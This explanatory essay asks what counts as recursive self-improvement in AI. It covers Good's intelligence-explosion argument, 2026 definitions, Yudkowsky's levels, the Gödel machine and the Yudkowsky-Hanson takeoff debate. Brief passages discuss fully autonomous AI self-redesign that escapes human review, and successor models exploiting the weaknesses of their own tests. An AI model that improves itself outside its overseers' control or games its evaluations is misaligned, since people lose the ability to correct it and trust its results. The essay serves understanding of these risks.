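# What counts as recursive self-improvement in AI: self-modification, reorganised knowledge and cooperating agents

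## The dispute and the definitions in use

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements. The idea dates from the 1960s, when nobody could build a machine that might attempt it. By 2026 the companies with the most capable AI models were using them to write code and run experiments for the next ones, and several described this work as RSI or a step towards it. Associated Press reporters Huamani and Ortutay reported in September 2026 that some leading companies count any contribution AI makes to improving models as RSI, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times).

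An imaginary laboratory makes the disagreement easier to see, and later sections return to it. The laboratory runs 100 copies of one AI model, and the copies do AI research. They could set about improving AI in five ways:

- (a) retrain their weights on their own output;
- (b) rewrite the scaffold they run in;
- (c) write notes that all the copies share;
- (d) divide into specialists;
- (e) design a successor.

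Deciding which of these is recursive self-improvement requires some vocabulary. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. They hold what the model learned in training, and all 100 copies start with the same ones. A model alone only turns an input into an output, so engineers put it in a loop with tools and memory to make an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a system built on a language model that observes its situation, chooses an action and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The scaffold, or harness, is everything around the model that makes this possible: instructions, tools, stored memory and the code that runs the loop. Memory here means text or other records that the scaffold saves and later gives back to the model as input, so an agent can use something it found out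 last week even though its weights have not changed.

Retraining changes a model's weights, rewriting the scaffold changes the code around them, and sharing notes changes only the memory. With specialisation, some copies might write training code while others read the results. A successor is a new model, perhaps with a new architecture.

People argue over which changes count as recursive self-improvement largely because of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. "Takeoff" can also mean the speed of that passage. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an "intelligence explosion" as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. There is little reason to expect such a chain from a laboratory that gets faster once and stays at the new speed, and more reason to expect it if each gain makes the next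 one come sooner.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, he reasons, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often drop.

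If such a machine exists, and designing machines is intellectual work, then it could design better machines than people can. Good's argument for an explosion is weaker, because a better machine must improve on a better design, which is harder, and he gives no reason to think that the machine's extra ability will outpace the extra difficulty.

Good's premises leave out how much more research each new design takes, so they are consistent with progress that either speeds up or slows down. Suppose each new model does research twice as fast as the one before. If each new design takes three times as much research as the last, the wait between models grows by half every time, even though every model is better than its predecessor. If each design takes only one and a half times as much research, the wait shrinks by a quarter every time.

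The philosopher David Chalmers later stated a premise that would help close the gap. His "proportionality thesis", which the economist Tom Cunningham quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is an empirical claim. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reply to Good that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if a bottleneck such as computing power, data or human labour weakens the loop.

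Good's argument does not require a machine to rewrite itself. In an earlier version, Good (1962) imagined that people would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard and work up to one that matched or surpassed the infant Newton. They would then school this machine, explain to it how it was built and have it design a larger and much more economical one. The new machine would be a successor, which is change (e) in the imaginary laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats the 1965 argument as a claim about feedback in technological development, and adds that the feedback can run through AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computers together.

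### Definitions in use in 2026

In the loosest usage, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means any feedback from AI to its own improvement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) files posts about RSI under the description "when AI systems help train their successors". Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, say that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk also use the term this way. RSI in this sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

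Cunningham and colleagues point out that a definition requiring only that a technology contribute to its own improvement fits almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. For example, engineers design computer chips on computers, but nobody takes that alone as a sign of an approaching explosion.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use a much stricter definition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. For them, RSI means an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They write that "we are not there yet" and that RSI is not inevitable. Two of the three possible futures they describe show where they draw the line. In one, AI laboratories see compounding efficiency gains while humans continue to set research directions and judge results. In the other, AI systems become capable of "full recursive self-improvement" and begin to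 build their successors. Both futures contain a feedback loop, but they differ in how much of the work people still do.

A month earlier, Anthropic had described something looser. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the research agenda of the company's institute on signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called that process recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has also used the term loosely. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI's claim to see "early signs" of RSI in today's systems.

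The METR researchers read Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, as reserving the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. Lambert's own wording, in the newsletter's *Lossy self-improvement*, is less exact. He lists three conditions: the loop is closed, so that models keep improving themselves and producing more models; it amplifies itself, so that the next models yield bigger improvements than the current ones; and it keeps running without losing efficiency.

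The meaning of "bigger" matters here. A score that rises by 10 per cent with each model goes from 100 to 110 to 121. The second gain is larger than the first, but if the models arrive at regular intervals, the growth is only exponential. Growth becomes faster than exponential when the percentage gains themselves rise, or when the same percentage gains arrive at ever shorter intervals. Since Lambert ties RSI to an intelligence explosion, the METR reading is reasonable, but he does not state that threshold himself. He expects no such loop in any case. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but calls the result "lossy self-improvement" because friction reduces the gains. The research that agents can automate is narrow, similar agents working in parallel repeat one another's work, and people still decide who gets computing power.

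In his newsletter *Import AI 460*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) distinguishes a "maximalist" version of RSI, in which an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, from a "more prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to show a compounding speedup. He puts the chance of the maximalist version by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. He argues that the prosaic version has already started at Anthropic. He could therefore write in the same month, without contradicting himself, that RSI had not arrived and that a form of it had begun.

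Clark's main evidence for the prosaic claim is an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, which he grants is not conclusive. Favaro and Clark call the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. They also report a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated about four times as much output with the company's Mythos Preview model as with no AI, though Favaro and Clark expect the real uplift was somewhat lower. These numbers are decent evidence that AI speeds up work at one company, as measured by that company, but weaker evidence of compounding, which would require the speedup to produce better models that then speed up the work again. Part of the rise may come from other inputs, such as more computing power for training.

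*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, an undated post on the online forum LessWrong, draws a different distinction. In "easy RSI", AI becomes so good at research that AI researchers replace the human ones and develop other, better AI. GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be an example. In "hard RSI", an AI modifies itself in some way other than changing the numerical values of its weights, and ends up more efficient with exactly the same memories and goals. This would include GPT-5 turning itself into something else with no loss of stored information. One example in the post, offered as completely unrealistic, is a language model that swaps one kind of internal component for another without damaging itself.

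"Easy" RSI here is close to what Clark calls maximalist. The author considers it easy because laboratories would only have to replace human researchers with artificial ones, whereas hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks. One reader objected that RSI is a continuum, since an AI coding tool that writes most of its own updates already closes part of the loop. Another could not see how "a new version of itself" differs from a successor. The author answered that memories and goals carry over to a new version but not to a successor.

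### What a survey of the definitions found

Cunningham collected definitions from 28 publications, from Good's 1965 paper to Clark's newsletter of June 2026, and charted which later works took up each term. Most terms appear in only one publication. The few shared terms are "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "recursive self-improvement", "explosive growth" and a recent group of terms for automating AI research and the software progress that might follow. The collection is one economist's selection and leans towards writing on growth and takeoff, so it cannot show how often engineers use each term.

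Even the shared terms have several meanings. Cunningham quotes the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who uses "singularity" for a point at which our old models must be discarded, and the economist William Nordhaus, who uses it for the moment when economic growth crosses 20 per cent a year. The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has also changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the term, applied it in 2007 to an AI designed for self-understanding and self-modification. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of an AI that designs an improved version of itself. By 2026 Favaro and Clark had made full autonomy central to the term's meaning.

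Cunningham's own remedy, with his co-authors, was to stop using RSI as a technical term. Cunningham and colleagues separate four ideas that people run together under it:

- A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow.
- Research is automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost, whether or not a company still employs the humans.
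- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.
- An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

A laboratory could have a feedback loop even if its research could not be automated. It could also automate all its research and still slow down, if each discovery made the next much harder.

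### Three questions behind the definitions

Much of the disagreement clears up once three questions are separated: what the change alters, who makes it, and whether it affects how further changes are made. Each definition answers only some of them.

| Definition | What changes | Who makes the change | What the feedback must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | Anything that helps to improve AI | AI and people in any mixture | Exist, at any strength |
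| Favaro and Clark | A successor | AI with full autonomy | Nothing stated |
| Lambert | New models | Models, in a closed loop | Yield bigger gains each time, with no loss of efficiency |
| Clark, maximalist | A successor | AI, autonomously | Nothing stated |
| Clark, prosaic | The productivity of AI laboratories | People with AI | Compound |
| LessWrong, easy | Other, better AI systems | AI researchers in place of humans | Nothing stated |
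| LessWrong, hard | The AI itself, beyond its weight values, with memories and goals intact | The AI itself | Nothing stated |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is the most permissive about what changes. It treats better code and designs as the narrowest conception of RSI, and also counts data that saves future mental effort and division of labour that frees resources for further growth. All five changes in the imaginary laboratory could then qualify: the successor and the rewritten scaffold as code and designs, the notes and retraining on the model's own output as data, and the specialists as division of labour. On this account, the "self" in the name means only that the process refers back to itself. Hard RSI is much narrower. It rules out both retraining, which changes only the values of the weights, and a successor trained from scratch.

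The question of who makes the change applies to all five. Chen and colleagues grade systems by who checks an improvement. In the first group, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal checks the changes while people audit the outcome. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. They place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed in the second group. In the imaginary laboratory, the copies might rewrite their scaffold while an engineer approves every edit, or they might install the new version themselves. The scaffold could be identical in both cases, but only the latter comes close to the autonomy that Favaro and Clark require.

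Researchers use "feedback" to mean two things. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes an RSI method as a set of choices about what changes, who produces the changes and how feedback guides which ones to keep. Feedback here is a signal of quality, such as a test score, and a system can use it to pick better and better answers without changing how it finds them. The second meaning, which is the one that matters for takeoff, is a loop from one improvement to the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement is produced, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) likewise separates a system that only keeps its changes from one whose changes affect later updates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the requirement more simply in *From Seed AI to Technological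 Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), writing that the system must get better at getting better.

If the 100 copies use their shared notes to record how to format a customer's invoices, they will do invoices faster but AI research no faster. If they record which experiments failed and why, they may waste fewer experiments next month, and choosing experiments better may lead to a better training method. The notes on failed experiments count as RSI for anyone who accepts any feedback, and they contribute to Clark's prosaic version if the savings compound. They don't meet Favaro and Clark's definition, because no successor has appeared, or the LessWrong post's hard version, which concerns a change to the AI's own design.

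## The case for requiring a system to change its own machinery

On the strict view of RSI, a system improves itself recursively only when its work changes its own machinery. The notes on failed experiments don't count, however much research they save. They give the 100 copies more information, but the copies still use the same machinery to read the notes and choose the next experiment.

The best-known argument for the strict view is Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a blog post from a long public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In a post the next day, he defined RSI as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, the procedures it thinks with.

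### Yudkowsky's five levels

Yudkowsky observes that a long chain of earlier processes does much of the work of solving any problem. Evolution built human brains, people used their brains to develop science, science produced a theory of gravity, and engineers use that theory to design bridges. He divides this chain into five levels and admits that the boundaries between them are partly arbitrary.

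| Level | What it covers | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection |
| Cognitive | The algorithms that do the thinking, mostly hidden from the thinker | The circuitry of the visual cortex |
| Metaknowledge | Discoveries about how to make discoveries | Science, mathematics |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity works |
| Object | The problem at hand | Building a bridge |

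In an AI, programmers do the job of natural selection, at least to begin with.

Normally each level acts on the ones below it. Suppose someone asks a very capable AI to write a chess program. The AI uses its knowledge of chess, its knowledge of how to solve programming problems, and the cognitive algorithms its programmers gave it. This produces a new chess program but leaves the AI unchanged.

Now suppose someone asks the AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI can treat this as one more programming problem. But it stores its own memories with the existing algorithm, which Yudkowsky calls X, so if it finds an improvement, X+1, it can rewrite its own code to use it. By solving an object-level problem, the AI has redesigned part of how it thinks, which only its programmers had done before. If a better memory also makes it a better programmer, it starts the next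 problem with an advantage that writing the chess program could not have given it.

Yudkowsky later gave Hanson a general definition, under which a scenario is recursive if a new feedback loop connects the final output of a chain of optimisations to the design of an optimiser near the start of the chain. His example is minds being made by other minds instead of by evolution. An AI that designs a successor, change (e) in the imaginary laboratory, therefore meets the definition even if it never edits itself. Rewriting the scaffold (b) could also meet it if the new code changes how the copies remember or reason. Shared notes (c) don't meet it because they add knowledge or at most metaknowledge. Specialists (d) don't meet it either, because Yudkowsky lists professional specialisation as metaknowledge.

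Retraining (a) is hard to classify because a neural network stores its knowledge and its methods of reasoning in the same weights. Yudkowsky grants that the distinction between the two is blurry in an AI, but expects that people can often draw it in practice. This is more plausible for a program with a separate memory algorithm than for a neural network.

### Why the level of a change might matter

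Yudkowsky singles out cognitive algorithms partly because he thinks people underrate them. People can see what they know and how they investigate, but not how the hippocampus stores a memory, so they don't think about how much worse their work would be if it did so slightly less well. He suggests that one has to look at a chimpanzee to see what different circuitry does. He also points to early AI projects in which researchers typed in large amounts of "knowledge" and got very little intelligence.

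The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that a difference between brains can matter enormously. It is weaker evidence about the changes an AI could make to itself, which might be far smaller than the difference between two species. Chimpanzees also lack the culture that humans grow up in, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of brain circuitry from those of knowledge.

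Yudkowsky also expects recursion to change how progress unfolds over time. A bond that pays $10 a year has paid $30 after three years if the owner spends the money. If the owner instead buys more bonds with each payment, the payments grow. He uses this example to explain why past trends may be a poor guide once an AI's output feeds back into its design, though he doesn't think a simple growth equation can describe a self-improving AI.

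A system that changes its own machinery need not improve quickly. A compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, could optimise its own code and become perhaps 50 per cent faster, but it would then have nothing left to improve. EURISKO, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, modified some of the rules it used to find new rules. The modified rules worked noticeably better and produced a few further modifications, but then progress stalled.

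Yudkowsky compares an AI improving its own design to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, and if it releases 1.0006, the reaction grows. Because such a small difference in feedback changes the outcome, he concludes that the AI should either stall or improve very quickly, and that progress at a pace humans could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

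Yudkowsky cites evolution as evidence that returns need not diminish quickly. Under roughly constant pressure, and without any insight into how brains work, natural selection produced better brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size. Hanson replied that a modest difference in brain size falls far short of showing that selection met no diminishing returns. He has a point, because brain size doesn't reveal how much searching it took to find the design. The timing of human evolution is more relevant, because later steps did not take ten times as long as earlier ones, but it comes from a single lineage. Yudkowsky also allows that an intelligent designer of minds might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution did not.

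### The Gödel machine

The memory example leaves open how the AI would know that X+1 is better than X. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) had already proposed a strict rule, under which the system should change itself only when it can prove that the change is worth making. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on formulas that refer to themselves inspired it.

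1. Programmers load a computer with an initial program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part is a proof searcher.
2. The programmers also supply axioms, which are formal statements that the proof searcher may take as given. These describe the hardware, the initial program itself, what the programmers know about the environment, and the machine's goal. The goal is a utility function, for example the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
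3. The proof searcher tests one small proof-generating program after another. Each can propose a rewrite of the machine's software, which Schmidhuber calls a *switchprog*, and try to prove something about it. It can extend the proof only by valid steps, so a false theorem can't slip in as long as the axioms are sound.
4. The search stops at a proof of the target theorem, which states that running the *switchprog* at a given moment has higher utility than leaving the software alone.
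5. The machine checks that this moment has not already passed, waits for it and hands control to the *switchprog*, which can rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

In simplified notation, the target theorem is

U(switch now) > U(keep the present program and go on searching).

The design is clever because the right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of keeping the present program, already includes the chance that the proof searcher will find a better rewrite later. A machine that proves the inequality has therefore shown that rewriting now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal". The rewrite is better than waiting only given the stated goal, the axioms and the proof searcher the machine started with, and it need not be the best program anyone could write.

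The left-hand side also counts the future effects of a rewrite. If a rewrite helped today but ruined the machine's ability to make later improvements, the machine could not prove the theorem for it unless the immediate gain outweighed the loss. This is why Schmidhuber says the design collapses all "meta-levels" into one. The machine doesn't need one program to improve its improver and another to improve that one, because a single proof covers the effects of a change on every later change.

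For instance, the machine might find a way to make part of its proof searcher twice as fast. It would only have to prove that the faster searcher is worth the short time needed to install it, without calculating the exact benefit. After the change, it could find further rewrites sooner. This is the loop Yudkowsky asks for, since the output of the search changes the machinery that does the searching.

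Schmidhuber also gives a contrasting example, in which the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as quickly as possible. It might then delete its proof searcher along with most of its other software. This change to its own machinery would be provably better by its own goal, but the machine would never improve again after making it.

### Why nobody has built a full version

Some obstacles are logical. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine can make only improvements whose value it can prove. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which it could never prove a target theorem, but he argues that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either.

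Engineers rarely prove that a change to a program will be useful. They try it, measure the result and keep it if it seems to help. Some of these changes turn out to be mistakes, but a machine that made only proven changes would miss many good ones.

Time is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's proof searcher divides its time among all possible proof-generating programs, and each program's share shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose these programs use ten different instructions and the shortest one that can prove a useful target theorem is 20 instructions long. The search could then take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone, or about three trillion years if the program takes one second. The machine could in principle rewrite the searcher to be much faster, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite. Schmidhuber expects limited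 rewrites to be easier to prove useful than complete ones, and the proofs can be short for simple tasks with well-chosen axioms.

For AI research, someone would have to write axioms that imply a given change to a neural network will make it better at designing neural networks. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can include probability theory, so the machine doesn't need certainty about the world. But it does need a formal description of what it is uncertain about, and nobody knows how to write one for a research laboratory.

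*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the systems built so far have dropped the requirement for proof and rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores. These systems include today's agents that edit their own code. They keep Schmidhuber's idea that a program can rewrite itself, but lose the guarantee that the rewrite is an improvement.

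Zhang and colleagues think that current language models also lack an adequate description of themselves, which the Gödel machine has. They build on the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that machines below some minimum complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. His self-reproducing machine had a working mechanism and a tape that held the machine's own description. By analogy, Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model in full control of its own improvement would need a usable description of its weights and of the mechanism that runs them. They find that today's models can monitor themselves to some extent, but see no evidence of complete access.

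Their argument concerns complete self-modification. Partial improvement requires less understanding, because an AI could replace its memory algorithm after studying only that algorithm and the parts that depend on it. Yudkowsky's example would still count as recursive even if the AI did not understand most of itself.

### Self-modification, weak and strong self-improvement

A system can change its own machinery without improving it, and can improve it without getting better at making improvements. Yampolskiy's survey of self-improving software, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, separates these abilities into three levels, which Zhang and colleagues summarise.

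- Self-modification alters a system's code without necessarily making it perform better. A polymorphic computer virus, for example, changes its own code as it spreads so that antivirus software won't recognise it.
- Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework. Zhang and colleagues give the example of neural architecture search, in which a program looks for better designs for a neural network. They say that returns on this level inevitably diminish.
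- Strong recursive self-improvement raises the ability to improve, and could set off a feedback loop with no obvious limit.

Suppose a program tries thousands of network designs and keeps the best. The network gets better, but the program goes on trying designs exactly as before, so the improvement is weak. The improvement would be strong if the new network took over proposing designs and proposed better ones than the old program did.

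Zhang and colleagues place virtually all current language models and agents on the weak level and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one. That judgement depends on what counts as the system. A coding model that helps engineers train a better coding model has a fixed learning algorithm while it runs, but the company around it may well be getting better at improving models.

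Yampolskiy's strong level also differs from Yudkowsky's requirement because it depends on what a change does, not where it happens. If the notes on failed experiments help the 100 copies to find better training methods, the copies have become better at improving AI, which is the effect his strong level requires. On Yudkowsky's account, they have only gained knowledge. By contrast, Yudkowsky's compiler rewrites its own machinery but gains only some speed and then stops improving. Anyone who cares about RSI because of takeoff therefore needs a reason to think that changes to machinery have effects that changes to knowledge can't match.

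### Human history as a test

Yudkowsky wrote his post partly to answer people who told him that humanity was already improving itself recursively. He replied that inventing agriculture, and using the food to support more professional inventors, is different from rewriting one's own source code. Culture passed on knowledge and better methods of finding it, but human brains stayed roughly the same over the past ten thousand years. Even if some populations evolved more industrious habits within a few centuries, as the economic historian Gregory Clark has suggested, Yudkowsky regards this as a small adjustment, unlike the new and complex adaptations that separate humans from chimpanzees.

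This distinction is sound, but the argument that only changes to machinery can drive acceleration conflicts with Yudkowsky's own account of history. He writes that while brains stayed constant, knowledge built on knowledge strongly enough to sustain itself, and that progress was exponential or slightly faster. Science and professional specialisation changed the rate of progress, and he adds that the much larger population made possible by farming may have contributed. In a postscript he is less confident that knowledge itself grew exponentially, but he stands by the claim for goods and resources.

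Hanson considers such loops more important. In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* (2008), he notes that a rising population has more people to develop innovations of every kind. One such innovation, farming, feeds more people, which completes the loop. Cheaper transport lets businesses trade over larger regions and specialise more, and some of them specialise in making better transport. Hanson considers the overall acceleration of human history the strongest evidence that growth can keep speeding up for more than a short while. He finds that most of this acceleration came in three sudden jumps in the growth rate.

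So growth accelerated over a very long period while the machinery of the human mind barely changed. A definition of RSI that excludes this history leaves out the only long-run example of the pattern that makes people worry about takeoff. Some writers use a much broader definition, for this kind of reason or for convenience. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "very inclusively", to cover even cases where humans still do almost all the work.

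Defenders of the strict view have a good reply. People made their past progress with fixed brains, so history can't show what they would have achieved if each generation had also redesigned the brain. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he and Hanson argued about economic models. Hanson had said that the simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky objected that extra speed and extra workers are not interchangeable. If new chips ran AI researchers a hundred times as fast, a laboratory could keep the same number of researchers and let each do a hundred years' work in a year, or it could run a hundred times as many at the old speed. Yudkowsky thinks the faster researchers would usually achieve more, because each round of scientific ideas builds on the last and adding researchers doesn't remove the need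 to go through the rounds in order.

Hanson answered that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from their number. If models should do this, growth driven by a larger population is a poor guide to growth driven by faster or better minds, and could well understate it.

The analogy with population is also weaker for the imaginary laboratory. Farmers who grew more food could raise more children, who became farmers and inventors. The laboratory can go from 100 copies to 1,000 only if it obtains more computing power or reduces how much each copy needs. The copies' ideas might help with both, but some of the chips, electricity and money must come from elsewhere.

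### Whether one project could pull ahead

Yudkowsky concluded that a single AI might leave everyone else behind. He expected a "fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, after which one system could produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. He wrote that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

The disagreement starts with what makes a mind capable. Hanson compares minds with cities in *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010). He cites an estimate that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people had organised themselves on it. Nobody fully understands that organisation, and nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and use it to build a city that makes all others obsolete. Cities work well because people got many details right, and each part depends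 on the others. Hanson thinks minds are like this too, so they will improve bit by bit, and no single insight will allow a vast redesign.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had already disagreed about Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts about the world by hand. In the comments on *I Heart Cyc* (2008), Yudkowsky said that he would not fear Cyc even with a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon, as long as they kept its architecture. In his view, more facts would not help a system that lacked the machinery to understand them. Hanson replied that computers do many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do. He argued that researchers should build whatever weak abilities are most likely to lead to stronger ones, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be one of them.

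Later language models partly support both sides. They acquired much of their ability from text written by millions of people, so accumulated content mattered a great deal. But they could use that text only because researchers had found algorithms that could learn from it, and hand-entered facts had not removed the need for such algorithms.

If capability comes mostly from many separate pieces, access to the pieces matters more than finding the best one. A project working alone would have to produce for itself what its rivals could buy from or share with one another. Farming and industry spread from one human society to another, but chimpanzees could not take up human inventions. Hanson expected any future jump in growth to be worldwide, unless new barriers to sharing information were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than the ones around farming and industry. On his account,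 an AI project could pull far ahead if others could not use what it had learned.

Hanson also distrusted how Yudkowsky reached his forecast. Start-ups often present "hockey-stick" plans, in which sales grow slowly and then rise sharply. Hanson imagined one defending its plan by showing that most mathematical models of demand produce either very slow or very fast growth. Investors would be right to reply that very few companies grow like that, whatever share of the models do. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, but pointed out that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law forbids such growth. He also thought that many things that slow a human economy, such as bad incentives, bureaucracy and taxes, would not apply inside a single mind.

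Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first. This causes diminishing returns regardless of institutions, so it should affect a lone AI too. Good left open how strong the effect would be, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had data to settle the question.

Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff relies on a difference between software and brains. An AI could install an improvement in itself at once, while people can't yet upgrade their brains and would have to follow events at their old speed. If each round of improvement took hours, rivals would have little time to copy the leader. But the argument holds only if each round is both quick and productive. An AI whose improvements required months of training on scarce chips would give its rivals much longer to respond.

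*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes the debate as iconic among transhumanists. Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which the essay considers less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took up the case for gradual progress, revisiting some of Hanson's arguments in 2018 and adding new ones.

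Whether a change alters an AI's machinery is a separate question from whether one project can keep the benefit, although Yudkowsky and Hanson often argued about both at once. An improved memory algorithm changes the machinery, but it is text that a company could publish or a rival could steal, and any AI of similar design could then run it. Notes on failed experiments leave the machinery unchanged, but a company that kept them secret could stay ahead while its rivals repeated the experiments.

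## Whose improvement it is: one program, a successor or a research organisation

A company that finds a better memory algorithm can install it in every AI it runs, which makes it hard to say what has improved itself. Suppose one of the 100 copies in the imaginary laboratory rewrites its scaffold and does better research, while the other 99 keep the old one. That copy has improved and the laboratory has improved slightly, but the model has not, because all 100 copies still have the same weights.

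The "self" in recursive self-improvement can mean at least three things: one program before and after a rewrite, a line of AI systems in which each builds the next, or a research organisation of models, people, computers and evaluators (the tests and graders that score results). What has to carry over from one round of improvement to the next depends on which meaning is used.

### What has to persist

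Yudkowsky's AI with the better memory and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine are both single programs that rewrite themselves and keep running. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that RSI fundamentally depends on this self-reference. A Gödel machine may rewrite every line of its code, so the code can't be what makes it the same program. But it accepts a rewrite only if that serves the goal it already has. If the goal changed with every rewrite, each version might be better by its own standard but worse by the previous version's, and nobody could say that the program had improved over the whole series.

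The program also has to keep what it has learned and its ability to make further changes. If a rewrite made the program faster but unable to read its stored memories, it would have to start again. A Gödel machine that deletes its proof searcher still has the same goal but can no longer improve itself.

The program's boundaries are harder to draw when the AI is a language model in a scaffold. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robots and other embodied agents, notes that people who build software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that leave the model frozen and improve something outside it. Such a loop improves the self if the self is the whole agent, but it only improves the self's tools if the self is the model.

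Other writers describe a line of successors. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes RSI as one AI system designing and creating a better one, which then does the same. Favaro and Clark's definition also concerns a successor. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain compares the new system to a child that goes on to have a child of its own.

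A model that builds its successor is no more capable afterwards than before, and the company may switch it off. For the process to be recursive, the improved ability to build AI has to persist in later models. Suppose model 2 writes better contracts than model 1 but is no better at AI research. Customers get a better product, but model 3 takes just as long to develop, so the improvement from model to model is not recursive.

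A line of successors also needs a stable definition of "better". Zittrain points out that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition, so systems a few generations later could be very different from the first. He thinks this shows how hard such a process is to start. If every generation sets its own test, a rising score is weak evidence of progress since the first generation. To measure that progress, someone would have to give the first and fifth models the same test, and even then the fifth might have learned to exploit the test's weaknesses.

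Building a model takes several kinds of work, which is a reason to treat the organisation as the "self" that improves. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists some of them. Data scientists work on theory, coders put it into practice, and systems engineers make it possible to scale a toy model up to full size. Others find or generate training data, and safety teams check the result. Some of these jobs are easier to automate than others. Human coders may soon never need to write a line of code, but it could be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

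An organisation can replace its models and staff without losing what it has gained, as long as its records, tests and working methods survive. If a laboratory lost its notes on failed experiments whenever it retired a model, the next model would repeat those experiments. The source of a gain matters too. A laboratory that speeds up only because investors bought it more chips has grown, but its earlier discoveries did not cause the speedup.

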